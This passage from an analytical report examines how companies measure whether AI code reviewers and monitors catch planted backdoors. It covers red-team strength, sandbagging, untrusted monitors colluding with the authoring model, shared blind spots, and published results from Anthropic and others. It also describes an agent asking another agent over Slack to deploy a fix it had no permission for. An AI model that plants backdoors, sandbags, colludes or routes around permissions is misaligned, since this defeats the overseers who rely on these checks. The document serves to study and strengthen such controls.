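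The experiment included only problems that people had already identified, an important limit that Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose some code has 100 problems, of which the earlier reviewer and the engineers found 60. A new reviewer that finds 54 of those 60 and none of the other 40 would score 90%, although it found only 54% of all 100 problems.

OpenAI's records from everyday use show a smaller difference. Authors changed their code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by its coding agent, compared with 53% on human-written ones. The company concludes that its reviewer remains similarly effective on both. These percentages measure how often authors act on comments, so they don't count problems the reviewer missed. Even experts can struggle to tell which comments are right. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) describes dismissing a comment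 on her own code and finding out after an hour's work that it was correct.

Belozerov, Barclay and Sami (2025), in *Secure Coding with AI*, made a more direct comparison. They searched 2,315 pieces of code from developers' conversations with ChatGPT and confirmed 56 vulnerabilities, 25 in code the developers had supplied and 31 in code ChatGPT had written. They then asked three newer models to find security problems in the files.

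| Reviewer | Found in developers' code | Found in AI-written code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 22 of 25 (88%) | 26 of 31 (84%) |
| GPT-5 | 21 of 25 (84%) | 23 of 31 (74%) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 19 of 25 (76%) | 26 of 31 (84%) |

Belozerov and colleagues conclude that all the models did slightly better on the developers' code, but their counts show that Claude did worse on it. There were too few flaws for any of the differences to mean much. GPT-5's true catch rate on developers' code could plausibly be anywhere from 11 points lower to 31 points higher than on AI-written code. A year earlier, an older model, GPT-4o, found 80% of the flaws in developers' code and 45% of those in AI-written code, but that test had only 32 flaws.

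The catch rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary review. The researchers found the flaws with automatic scanners before confirming them by hand, so the test left out any flaw the scanners missed. They also asked the models specifically to look for security problems. The models reported extra problems in every file, including several in a harmless one-line program that writes a message to an error log. The code was also unlike a company's codebase. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* explains that many of the pieces were incomplete and lacked the surrounding project.

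### Blind spots that writer and reviewer share

The main doubt about using one model family to both write and review code is that the reviewer may share the writer's mistakes and so miss them. If a model misunderstands how a library handles expired passwords, it may write code with a security hole and then judge that code correct when reviewing it. OpenAI uses the same underlying model for the agent that writes code and the reviewer that checks it. Trębacz and colleagues say there is no clean, direct way to measure whether the model is learning to avoid its own checks.

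Testing a reviewer on planted flaws can overstate how well it catches accidental ones. A model that plants a flaw on instruction probably understands it well enough to recognize it when reviewing code, but many of the model's accidental flaws are ones it doesn't understand. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of the flaws it understands and 10% of those it doesn't. If it doesn't understand 5% of the planted flaws and half of the accidental ones, it will catch 86% of the planted flaws but only 50% of the accidental ones.

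A model that deliberately plants a backdoor may have a good idea of what a copy of itself tends to overlook in review. The copy might also recognize the backdoor and choose not to report it, which a test of its ability to find backdoors can't rule out.

Using a model from another company may help less than one would hope. In the results published by Belozerov and colleagues, GPT-4.1 missed ten of the 56 flaws. GPT-5, from the same company, found two of those ten. Claude Opus 4.1, from a different company, also found two, although it found 80% of all the flaws. All three models missed the same six flaws. If their misses had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

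This is a small sample, and two of the six seem to be the same flaw in two versions of one file. Some flaws may also be hard for any reviewer to find, or so minor that a model could reasonably ignore them. But the pattern fits older evidence about human programmers. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities independently write 27 versions of the same program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance, probably because some parts of the problem were difficult for everyone.

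A company can measure the overlap the same way it measures what human reviewers add, by counting how many of the first reviewer's misses the second one finds. In the example above, a second reviewer with an 80% catch rate found only 20% of what the first had missed. Adding it would have reduced the misses from ten to eight, rather than to two.

Running code is a more independent check than asking for another opinion, because a program's output doesn't depend on what a reviewer believes about it. But someone still has to choose the tests. Guo and colleagues warn that tests written by the coding agent may miss the same errors the agent missed in the code, so they used a separate generator to write the tests.

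### Adjusting the catch rate for a company's own code

If a company knows how its checks perform on each kind of change, it can calculate an overall catch rate for its own mix of work. Write w for the share of changes in each category and k for the catch rate in that category. The overall rate is

w₁ × k₁ + w₂ × k₂ + … ,

with the shares adding up to 1. Suppose the checks catch 95% of backdoors in small changes and 70% in large ones. Two companies use the same checks, but one makes mostly small changes and the other mostly large ones.

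| | Small changes | Large changes | Overall catch rate | Misses per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 90% | 10% | 92.5% | 75 |
| Company B | 40% | 60% | 80% | 200 |

Company B would miss nearly three times as many backdoors as company A. If it relied on company A's published catch rate, it would overestimate its own by 12.5 percentage points, even if company A's test were perfect.

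The shares should reflect where backdoors are likely to be, which may differ from how the changes are distributed. Suppose company A's small changes average 50 lines and its large ones 1,000. The large ones are only 10% of changes but contain about 69% of the new lines. If backdoors are spread evenly over lines rather than changes, the overall catch rate is about 78%. An AI that can choose when to insert a backdoor would do it in a large change, so the relevant catch rate is 70%.

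A test that copies company A's mix also provides little evidence about large changes. Suppose the red team plants 270 of its 300 backdoors in small changes and 30 in large ones, and the checks catch 21 of those 30. The measured catch rate for large changes is 70%, but the 95% lower bound is 53%. With 150 attempts in each category and the same measured rate, the bound would be 63%. It is therefore better to plant many backdoors in every important category and adjust for the company's mix afterward.

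If testers divide the test too finely, each combination has too few attempts for a reliable estimate of the miss rate. Two sizes, three programming languages, two levels of outside context and two levels of clarity in the task description make 24 combinations. With 300 attempts, each combination gets 12 or 13. Even if the checks caught all 12 attempts in one combination, the true miss rate there could still be 22%. Testers therefore have to choose the few differences that matter most for their checks, and they may not know in advance which those are.

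The mix can be hard to describe. Reliability engineers call the distribution of ways people use a program its operational profile, and they need it to turn a count of bugs into an estimate of how often users will encounter one. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered* (2026) calls this profile notoriously hard to estimate. A software company can describe its pull requests more easily because it has a record of every one. It can sort them by size and language automatically, but judging how clearly someone specified a task takes more work.

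A company cannot adjust the result for kinds of code that the red team never tested. If 15% of company A's changes are in an untested language, and the 92.5% applies to the rest, the company can be confident only that its checks catch at least 0.85 × 92.5%, or about 79%, of evenly spread backdoors. It could assume that backdoors in that language are no harder to catch than in the others, but the test provides no evidence for that.

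The mix of small and large changes also shifts over time. At Meta, the average change that a person merged more than doubled in length in a year. If company A's share of large changes rose from 10% to 40%, its overall catch rate would fall from 92.5% to 85% and its misses would double, with no change to the checks. Even if the company had meanwhile improved its catch rates to 96% on small changes and 74% on large ones, the overall rate would still have dropped to about 87%.

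## How the result depends on the strength of the red team

The catch rate depends on which attacks the red team thinks of, because it can try only some of the ways an AI might try to get a backdoor past a company's checks. The company can adjust the rate for its own mix of code because it has a record of every pull request, but it has no such record of the possible attacks.

### Why more effort can only lower the figure

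Suppose the payroll company's red team tries three attack policies, and the checks catch 97%, 92% and 86% of the backdoors planted under them. If the AI would pick the policy most likely to succeed, the relevant catch rate is the lowest, 86%. Testing a fourth policy could lower that rate or leave it unchanged, but couldn't raise it.

Write k(a) for the catch rate against attack policy a, T for the policies that the red team tried and A for all the policies open to the AI. Since T is only part of A,

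(lowest k(a) in T) ≥ (lowest k(a) in A).

The lowest catch rate the red team finds is therefore an upper bound on the worst-case catch rate. The confidence bound in the payroll example is a lower bound, and it applies only to the policy tested. Catching 43 of 50 backdoors supports a catch rate of at least 75% against the policy that produced those 50. Against the best policy available to the AI, the rate could be anywhere from zero to roughly 86%, and planting another thousand backdoors under the old policy would not show how close to zero it is.

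The inequality applies to true catch rates, and to the lowest rate rather than the average. The lowest measured rate among many small samples is partly due to chance, so the red team should run its best policy again on fresh tasks. The average is about 92% in this example, and a red team could raise it by adding weak policies.

The table continues the example with invented figures. The checks stay the same throughout.

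| Red-team effort (person-weeks) | Attack policies tried | Lowest catch rate so far | Misses per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 97% | 30 |
| 2 | 2 | 92% | 80 |
| 4 | 3 | 86% | 140 |
| 8 | 7 | 74% | 260 |
| 16 | 15 | 66% | 340 |
| 32 | 30 | 63% | 370 |

A company would report a catch rate of 97% if its red team stopped after one week, but 63%, with twelve times as many misses, if the team continued for 32 weeks. Neither number means much without knowing how long the red team worked. The whole curve is more useful because it shows whether the rate was still falling when the team stopped. At four weeks it was falling fast, so the 86% measured then is a poor guide to the worst case. By 32 weeks it had nearly levelled off, which is mildly reassuring, although it could mean only that this team had run out of ideas. It would be better evidence if a second team, working separately,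 also ended up near 63%.

Smartcard testers already report attack effort in a standard form. Under ENISA's draft EU guidance, *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), they score each successful attack by the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment it requires. Devising an attack in less than a day earns 1 point for time, and needing more than a month earns 5. Testers separately score the effort of repeating the attack on another card, since one attacker may write instructions that others follow. This distinction probably matters for AI too, because many copies of a model could reuse an attack policy that was hard to find the first time. Under the same guidance, testing a new chip from scratch should take about three person-months, so that certificates from different laboratories are roughly comparable. The published proposals discussed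 so far include no comparable norm for control evaluations.

### What makes a red team strong

The result depends first on the ability of the attacking model. A company that tests its checks with last year's model and then deploys this year's has not measured how well the checks work against the model it deploys. The result also depends on the people directing the attacking model, since an experienced security engineer may think of attack policies that neither the model nor an ordinary developer would.

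Red teams also differ in how much they know about the checks. A coding agent that works in a company's codebase every day may be able to read documents that give the monitor's instructions and the size of the audit budget, or even the code that runs the checks. The company should give this information to the red team unless it has confirmed, rather than just assumed, that its agents can't see it.

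Practice also makes a red team stronger. A team that can make many attempts and see the score for each will improve faster than one that submits 50 changes and gets a total at the end. An AI at work might get fewer tries and less feedback, so a red team with unlimited practice could be stronger than the real threat in this respect. But the AI may have months on the job, while the red team usually has weeks.

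A red team can be far more successful if it adapts its attacks to the particular checks being tested. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that 12 defenses for language models were far weaker under adaptive testing than their developers had first reported.

### Models that refuse or hold back

A red team may be weak because its model won't cooperate. Suppose testers assign 300 tasks and the model openly refuses to plant a backdoor in 60 of them. The checks catch 192 of the other 240 backdoors, or 80%. If the testers count the refusals as failed attempts, the catch rate rises to 252 out of 300, or 84%. Testers can easily avoid this mistake because they can see the refusals.

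Deliberately poor attempts are harder to deal with. Suppose that in 80 of the 240 cases the model planted something so clumsy that the checks were certain to catch it. The checks then caught only 112 of the 160 serious attempts, and the rate that matters is 70%. The totals would not reveal this. Holding back has the same effect on the catch rate whether the model does it because its training discourages sabotage, even on instruction, or because it is scheming to get the company to trust the checks.

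*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a way to test whether people can detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by a model. A red team of three or four people prepares several models, some of which sandbag on evaluations that the team chooses. A separate team of similar size, which doesn't know how the models were trained, must identify which models are sandbagging and on which evaluations. To win clearly, it must be at least 90% confident that each sandbagging model is sandbagging and no more than 50% confident that any honest model is, and it must give evidence that a referee finds reasonably legible. A company could run a similar exercise before relying on its own judgment that a model made a real effort to attack.

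The company can also ask human experts to write some of the backdoors. If the checks catch 90% of the model's backdoors but only 65% of the experts', even though the model writes ordinary code as well as they do, the company should suspect that the model held back. The model may just be worse at writing backdoors, but either way the experts' 65% is the better upper bound on the share of backdoors the checks would catch.

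### When the monitor may not cooperate

The payroll company uses a trusted monitor. If it switched to untrusted monitoring, a copy of the coding model would read every pull request. An ordinary control evaluation would instruct only the copy that writes the code to attack, and its result would depend on the monitor reporting what it finds.

If the copy instead gave the planted changes low scores, none of them would be among the ten that engineers read closely, and the catch rate would fall to zero unless some other check stopped them.

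A company can't handle this by averaging over the chance that the monitor is honest, because the author and the monitor are the same model. The catch rate matters only when the author is planting backdoors of its own accord. Even if the company thinks there is only a 10% chance that the model is scheming, the chance that the monitor is honest in those cases is much lower than 90%.

When the monitor is a copy of the model that writes the code, the red team has to control the behavior of both. Testers can report one catch rate for a monitor that does its best and another for a monitor that helps the attacker. The second rate measures what the other checks catch without the monitor. The real catch rate may fall between the two, because even copies that share an aim have to act on it without being detected. A company that wants to rely on the higher rate needs separate evidence that the monitor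 will try to catch attacks.

### Covert tests at US airports

Airport security has used red teams of different strengths for years. In 2015, undercover testers working for the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security tried to carry weapons and simulated explosives through checkpoints. Screeners reportedly failed 67 of 70 tests (The Washington Times, 2015). Officials played this down by implying that the testers had training in getting around security. John Roth, the inspector general, replied that they were auditors with no specialized background. In his testimony to Congress that November, *TSA* (Roth, 2015), he added that the tests covered eight airports of different sizes, with consistent results at all of them.

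The testers' lack of training made the result worse for the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints. If auditors can get through 67 times out of 70, trained attackers presumably can too. A weak red team is enough to show that checks are poor. But if the screeners had caught the auditors 67 times, that would have been only weak evidence that they could catch professionals.

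TSA's own tests had sometimes produced better results. According to *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by Congress's auditors at GAO, the agency concluded in 2015 that earlier results from one of its two covert testing programs were unreliable and that screeners' real performance was probably worse. It then hired a contractor to run independent tests. But internal testers aren't always more lenient. Roth told a House subcommittee that other covert tests by TSA had given results very similar to his, Defense Daily reported.

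A later report with the same main title, GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), made a more careful comparison. GAO analyzed about 15,600 tests from an 18-month period in which testers from TSA headquarters and staff at the airports ran the same scenarios. At checkpoints, the headquarters testers recorded lower detection rates in all three six-month periods, and the gap was larger than TSA's standard for reliable data allowed. For checked baggage, the two groups' results were close enough to meet the standard.

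GAO's staff also watched some of the tests. Screeners passed all of those run by airport staff and failed many of those run by headquarters. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during the tests, which may have warned the screeners. At another, a screener said that colleagues often recognized a test because the testers always used the same bag. About 80 airport teams built their own test items, so some items were probably easier to spot than others.

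Software companies could easily make the same mistakes. If every planted pull request comes from the same account or arrives during the week of the security exercise, engineers will know which ones to read carefully. To fix this, TSA compared the two groups' results and, from fiscal year 2018, included the size of the gap in the performance reviews of the officials who ran security at the airports. A company could have outsiders repeat some of its internal red team's tests and compare the results.

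The inspector general tested checkpoints again in 2017. DHS OIG's public summary, *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017), confirms that the testers found vulnerabilities in both the screeners' performance and their equipment, but gives no failure rate. Good Morning America reported that screening failed more than half of the tests. That may be an improvement on the earlier 67 failures out of 70, or the second set of tests may have been easier. The public can't tell which, because a change in catch rate shows a change in the checks only if the red team was equally strong both times.

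### Simulated attacks on banks

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets minimum standards for red-team tests, in which hired attackers try to break into the live systems of important financial firms. The firms therefore can't decide alone how strong the red team is. The active phase must last at least 12 weeks. An external team normally needs a manager with five years' experience of such tests and at least two other members with two years each. Only a small group inside the firm may know about the test, because security staff who expected it would probably be more alert than usual.

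The red team may still get stuck where a real intruder wouldn't. *TIBER-EU framework* (2025), the European Central Bank's guide to red-team tests, points out that real intruders may prepare for months and ignore the law. It therefore lets the firm give its testers a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, when they can't get any further. The testers must log this help, and the firm may not simply switch off its defenses or hand over the target. The equivalent in a control evaluation would be to tell the red team something the AI could have learned over months of work, and to mark the results that depended on it.

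Britain has a similar program, for which the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarizes 13 tests in which the attackers imitated state hackers, organized criminals and malicious insiders. It counts 469 successful tactics, an average of 36 per test, and describes the weaknesses behind them, including poor passwords and badly tuned monitoring. It gives no overall catch rate. A handful of elaborate scenarios can show a bank what to fix, but the sample is far too small to estimate how often its defenses would fail.

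A software company that wants to cut review needs to know both things. Its red team could spend most of its time looking for the best attack policy, as the banks' testers do, and then use that policy on several hundred fresh tasks to measure the rate.

### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Even a strong red team makes far fewer attempts than an AI could make in a year. Jones and colleagues forecast failures in large deployments from the riskiest inputs in a small test. They estimate the probability that each query produces the unwanted behavior, either by running the query many times or by calculating the probability from the model's outputs.

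The forecast relies on a regularity in the highest probabilities. Let p be the level that about one query in n exceeds. For large n,

−ln p ≈ C / nᶜ,

where the researchers fit the constants C and c to the ten riskiest queries in the test. Each time n grows tenfold, −ln p shrinks by the same factor.

Suppose about one query in 100 has a probability p above 0.1%, and about one in 1,000 has a probability above 1%. Between those two thresholds, −ln p falls from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 again gives 3.1, or a probability of about 4.6%, for one query in 10,000. Dividing once more gives a probability of about 13% for one query in 100,000. A company that tested 1,000 queries and saw nothing much above 1% should therefore expect a much riskier query in a deployment a hundred times larger.

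When Jones and colleagues forecast the riskiest query in a larger set, they underestimated its probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. They also used the forecasts to choose between spending a fixed red-teaming budget on many queries from a cheap model and spending it on fewer from a more expensive one. They chose the better option in 63% of 223 cases, and in 79% of those where the choice made a large difference.

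For planted code, a query would be a planted change, and p would be the chance that the checks miss it. Testers could estimate p by running the monitor on the same change repeatedly. But Jones and colleagues studied requests for dangerous chemical and biological information and multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions, not backdoors. Their deployments were at most a thousand times larger than their tests. Each forecast also depends on only ten queries, so an unlucky test set can make it inaccurate.

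More importantly, the method assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. The adversaries in the experiments did not adapt, so the forecast can estimate what would happen if an AI followed the red team's attack policy 100,000 times instead of 1,000, but not what would happen under a better policy. The forecast also fails for an AI that attacks only when it is confident that no one is testing it, because its probability of attacking is close to zero on every test task, which leaves no trend to extrapolate.

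### How strong the red team should be

Suppose the payroll company has decided that if the catch rate is at least 80%, it will stop skimming the 190 pull requests that its monitor ranks low. With the figures in the table, the monitor would meet that threshold after four weeks of red-teaming but miss it after eight. Managers who want to cut review therefore have a reason to end the test early, so the company should fix the amount of red-teaming in advance, along with the threshold.

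A company that fixes the red team's effort must still decide how much effort is enough. The main argument against demanding the strongest possible red team is that it could keep engineers reviewing code unnecessarily. If skimming takes ten minutes per pull request, the company spends about 32 hours of engineers' time a day on it. It would keep spending that time because experts found a successful attack policy after months of work, even if its model would never attack or could never have found that policy. Jones and colleagues similarly note that searching hard for bad behavior can turn up cases too rare ever to occur in practice. And since a determined team can nearly always find something, a worst-case standard might keep people reading code indefinitely, whatever the model was like.

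The argument against a weaker red team is that a company using one assumes part of what the test should establish. A company that leaves out an attack policy because "our model wouldn't do that" is relying on the model's good intentions, which a control evaluation is meant to avoid. Even a worst-case search may be too lenient, since it can be aimed at the wrong place and miss real failures, as Jones and colleagues also note.

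A middle position is to assume the worst about the model's motives but not about its abilities. It is very hard to test whether a model would attack, but the company can at least partly measure whether it could devise a given attack policy. The company can ask the model to devise policies on its own, with the information and computing power it would have at work, and then add experts to provide a safety margin. If the model alone lowers the catch rate to 86%, and eight weeks of expert help lower it to 74%, the company could base its decision on 74% rather than on the 63% that took 32 weeks.

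For tests of banks, the ECB similarly wants scenarios based on what real attackers do, not on everything that is theoretically possible. But it allows one of the three scenarios in a test to be speculative, so that testers can try methods no one has used yet. A software company could also reserve a share of its red team's time for untried methods.

This seems the most reasonable of the three positions, but a serious weakness is that a company has to estimate its model's abilities from tests in which the model may hold back, whereas banks can study attacks that criminals have already carried out. The margin also shrinks whenever the company deploys a more capable model, and there may be no margin if the model is already better at this work than the experts.

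## What companies that cut human review have measured

A few of the companies that have cut human review have published the results. Nearly all of their figures are about ordinary bugs and speed, such as how many changes a team had to revert, how many incidents followed and how much faster code shipped. Anthropic has published the most detail.

### How Anthropic decides who approves a change

Anthropic released an AI tool called Code Review in March 2026 and said it would not approve pull requests because "that's still a human call", according to ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’*. In June, Fung (2026), who directs engineering for the Claude Code team, wrote in *Running an AI-native engineering org* that the team left style, bugs and tests to Claude but still wanted human experts to review security-sensitive code and legal risk. She expected the balance to shift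 with each new model. By October, the team was merging low-risk changes without human approval.

Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, attributes the change mainly to volume. In the repository that holds most of Anthropic's code, the number of changes merged per day rose from about 2,500 in May to more than 30,000 in September. Claude Code's separate repository is under similar pressure. The team wants most of its pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, without an increase in reverts or incidents.

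Every change first goes through automated tests, a bug review by several AI agents and a separate AI security review. An unresolved finding from either review blocks the merge. A classifier then reads the change and assigns it to a risk tier, which sets the number of people who must approve it. The Japanese technology site @IT summarizes the tiers:

| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
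| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions behind a flag | None, if the automated reviews pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, and sensitive areas such as caching, the automatic updater and system prompts | One |
| High | The riskiest code, and a few cases that always need two people | Two |

A flag turns a feature on or off without a new release. A second classifier can trigger human review even when the tier doesn't require it, and changes to some parts of the codebase always need human review.

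These tiers seem to be based on how much damage an accident could do and how easily the team could undo it. That is sensible for bugs but may not reflect which code an attacker would target. Changes to the automatic updater need only one approval, like ordinary product changes, even though the updater installs new code on users' computers and is therefore an attractive place for a backdoor.

### Shadow mode, red-teaming and sampling

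Anthropic doesn't let new AI reviewers approve code changes immediately. Clinton, of the company's security team, wrote in August 2026 that they start in shadow mode, posting comments for people to approve "until trust is earned". Staff also test them by trying to insert malicious changes. Once a reviewer can approve changes, the company logs each approval and the reasoning behind it, and people check a sample weighted toward riskier changes.

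Shadow mode can provide some of the evidence a company needs before it removes human reviewers, because people and the AI review the same changes. Suppose the AI would have approved 800 of 1,000 pull requests, and people found a real problem in 24 of those 800. Removing the people would let at least 24 problems through. This comparison works best if people record their verdicts before they see the AI's comments. Otherwise they may adopt its opinion, and the two will seem to agree more than they do.

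Shadow mode alone provides almost no evidence about how well the AI catches backdoors, since the 1,000 changes may not contain any. But it is a good time to plant some, because human reviewers are still in place and the company can measure both what the AI catches and what people catch after the AI misses it. Clinton describes shadow mode and red-teaming together, but he doesn't give a catch rate or the standard a reviewer has to meet.

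Anthropic has released miss rates for a different check, the classifier that approves commands in Claude Code's auto mode. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026), the classifier at first missed 12% of simulated cyberattacks in a test with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, and missed 7% after improvements. If the second test reused attacks that had guided the improvements, 7% is probably too low. Still, this shows that a company can publish a miss rate without describing the attacks, and Anthropic could do the same for its code reviewers.

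A company can use the sample of automated approvals to estimate how often the AI approves something it shouldn't, but it has to correct for checking riskier-looking changes more often. Suppose an AI approves 10,000 changes in a month. People check 1% of the 9,000 safest-looking changes and find one bad approval among those 90. They also check 20% of the other 1,000 and find six among those 200.

The raw share of bad approvals is 7 out of 290, or 2.4%. But each sampled change in the first group represents 100 changes, while each in the second represents only five. The estimate is 1 × 100 + 6 × 5 = 130 bad approvals, or 1.3%. A single finding accounts for 100 of the 130, so the estimate is very uncertain. The true number among the safest-looking changes could plausibly range from a handful to more than 500. Weighting the sample toward risky changes is a good way to find bad approvals, but the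 company learns least about the changes that people no longer read.

Clinton doesn't report the size of Anthropic's sample or what people found in it, but he does give one example of a human check that worked. After a model upgrade, an agent that investigated incidents but had no permission to deploy fixes asked another Claude agent over Slack to make the change for it, and a human reviewer stopped this. Clinton concludes that a company should limit what agents can access and do, instead of relying on the agents' instructions or on beliefs about a model's capabilities. One case can't show how often people catch such problems, but averages over thousands of routine changes would hide a rare event like this.

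### Fewer reverts per change

Wang reports that from June to September 2026, the Claude Code team more than doubled the number of pull requests it merged, while the share it had to revert fell by more than 40%. These are good results for ordinary software quality, and they make it unlikely that the team was shipping many obvious bugs.

The fall in the share doesn't necessarily mean there were fewer reverts. For example, if the team merged 1,000 pull requests in June and reverted 50, then merged 2,000 in September and reverted 60, the share would fall from 5% to 3%, a 40% drop, even though the number of reverts rose by a fifth. When output doubles, the share has to fall by half to keep the number of reverts the same.

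Several things besides better review could lower the share:

- The coding model may have improved, so that there were fewer bugs to catch.
- The mix of changes may have shifted toward documentation and other work that people rarely revert.
- Agents may have split the same work into more pull requests. One faulty change in a batch of five gives a lower revert rate than one faulty change in a batch of two.
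- Engineers may have handled more failures in other ways. The team can turn off a flag or write a fix on top of the faulty code, and neither counts as a revert.
- The September changes had less time to go wrong. Wang's post appeared on October 15, only about two weeks after the last of them merged. This probably matters less than the other explanations, since most reverts are likely to come within days, and it doesn't matter at all if the team counted reverts over a fixed period after each merge.

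To help separate these explanations, the team could have kept requiring human approval for a random half of its low-risk changes, as a control group, and compared the two halves. Without that comparison, its figures reflect the combined effect of everything that changed over the summer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) acknowledges this, describing Claude's review as "one layer of a broader process" on the team.

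The AI reviewer was also changing. According to @IT, engineers found that it sometimes raised new problems round after round. One pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review and repair in a night. The team traced the places the reviewer kept flagging and found that about 59% were in code that had been there since the first review, so it had missed many of the later problems the first time.

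The team then changed the rules for repeat reviews. The share of internal pull requests that passed after a single round rose from 65% to 78%, and the average number of reviews fell from 2.08 to 1.32. Fewer rounds save time, but the reviewer could also catch fewer problems if the first round misses some that later rounds would find. The team therefore tracks both the number of rounds and the share of known bugs that the reviewer finds.

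Wang calls revert and incident rates "guardrails", meaning that if either rises, the team has only moved human work from review to repair. Incidents are usually too rare to be a good guardrail. If a team has ten incidents in one quarter and ten in the next, with the same number of changes, the underlying rate could have more than doubled or fallen by more than half. Non-inferiority trials are designed to prevent the mistake of calling that result "no increase". @IT reports that the team does not yet have an automatic way to tighten approvals when reverts or incidents rise, and that its engineers want one before they let more changes merge without human review.

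Reverts and incidents also don't measure how well knowledge of the code spreads through the team, which Wang describes as the second purpose of code review. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) highlights the team's statement that nobody holds a complete picture of the codebase. Engineers who want to understand part of it ask Claude for an explanation, which takes a few minutes. This may be a good tradeoff for everyday work, but it is more worrying for detecting sabotage, because the people who might notice something odd would be relying on an explanation from the model that wrote the code.

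### Bugs behind past incidents

Anthropic also examined past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. Clinton writes that the company's current automated processes would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. All of those bugs had passed the checks in place at the time, so this result supports adding AI review. It is much weaker evidence for removing human reviewers, because the bugs they stopped never caused an incident and so aren't in the sample.

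Suppose that in a year human reviewers stopped 100 serious bugs and missed 30, which then caused incidents. An AI reviewer would have caught ten of the 30, or a third. If it would also have caught 70 of the 100 that people stopped, the three possible arrangements compare as follows:

| Who reviews | Serious bugs that get through |
|---|---|
| People only | 30 |
| People and AI | 20 |
| AI only | 20 + 30 = 50 |

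In this example, the AI reviewer catches a third of the bugs behind past incidents, yet replacing people with it would let through two thirds more bugs than before. If it would have caught 95 of the 100 bugs that people caught, the last row would be 25, and the replacement would be an improvement. Anthropic's figure is consistent with either case. To find out which case applies, a company has to run its AI reviewer on the old pull requests in which people found serious problems, using the code as it was before anyone fixed it.

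The third may also be an overestimate. Clinton says the review agents can draw on records of past incidents. An agent that can read an account of an incident will almost certainly recognize the bug that caused it. Clinton doesn't say whether the company withheld those records for the comparison.

The Claude Code team runs a more systematic version of this test. According to @IT, the team collected pull requests that had caused incidents or needed reverting, and engineers who knew the code confirmed each bug and its location. The team runs its AI reviewer on this set every day and rescores it after any change to its prompt, tools or model, so it should notice quickly if an update makes the reviewer worse. But the set contains only bugs that somebody eventually noticed, and after months of adjustments the reviewer may do better on these examples than on new ones.

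Two other numbers from Anthropic, which ITPro reported in March, are not catch rates. The share of the company's pull requests that receive substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced its Code Review tool, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of the tool's findings as incorrect. The increase in comments means that the reviewer raises more problems, but it doesn't show how many it misses. The 1% figure measures false alarms and may understate them, because engineers who ignore a bad comment may not bother to mark it.

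### Claude Ship

In November 2026, Anthropic began selling a similar process to other companies under the name Claude Ship. It combines Code Review with two new agents, both in beta. PR Steward fixes failed tests and responds to review comments but doesn't approve anything. Claude Approvals can approve pull requests under rules that each team writes in a policy file.

Some design features make it harder for an agent to loosen its own rules. According to Anthropic's product documentation, *Claude Approvals*, the system reads the policy from the main version of the code, so a pull request can't relax the policy that applies to it. If several rules cover a change, the strictest one applies. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) says that the command for handing a change over to Claude won't commit edits to files that set rules for agents, which a person has to commit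 separately.

Anthropic warns that Claude Ship may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities. ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* reports that Anthropic recommends most customers first run Claude Approvals in observe-only mode "to build confidence". In this mode, the system shows what it would have decided but approves nothing. The advice is sound, but as with shadow mode, the trial provides little evidence about sabotage unless the customer also plants some flaws.

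Observe-only mode can also reduce review coverage. In *Claude Approvals 的 observe 模式，不等於零副作用*, a post on a Taiwanese developer site, ryanvale (2026) points out that adding a policy file can turn off automatic code review for pull requests whose files all fall under the policy, unless a matching rule specifies it. The Approvals check usually ends as "neutral", which GitHub treats as a pass. A team could see a passing check on a change that the AI reviewer never read, so customers should count the changes it examined rather than rely on passing checks.

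Customers can also choose a quick, standard or deep review for each repository and set monthly spending limits, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026). Choosing a shallower review to save money could lower the catch rate. In March, a review with the preview version of Code Review generally cost $15 to $25, according to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. At that price, reviewing the payroll company's 200 daily pull requests would cost $3,000 to $5,000 a day.

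### Intercom, Honeycomb and Cloudflare

Intercom, which makes customer service software, automatically approves 19% of its pull requests. Its number of deployments doubled while downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35%, and Clinton cites these results as support for Anthropic's approach. If both figures cover the same period, downtime per deployment fell by about two thirds.

Downtime depends on both the number of failures and how long each one lasts. If the number of failures had stayed the same but engineers had repaired each one in 39 minutes instead of 60, downtime would still have fallen by 35%. Faster repair is not evidence that AI approval lets through fewer faults. People also still approved 81% of the changes, so most of the improvement may be unrelated to automatic approval.

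A newsletter from the design company ZURB reports that the pull requests AI approves at Intercom ship five times faster than those people approve, and that engineers revert fewer of them. But a risk score decides whether AI or a person reviews each change, so the two groups of changes differ in risk. Suppose engineers revert 1% of low-risk changes and 4% of all others, whoever approves them. If the AI approves only low-risk changes and people approve the rest, the AI's revert rate will be a quarter of the human reviewers' rate. For a fair comparison, Intercom would have to send a random share of the changes eligible for automatic approval to human reviewers.

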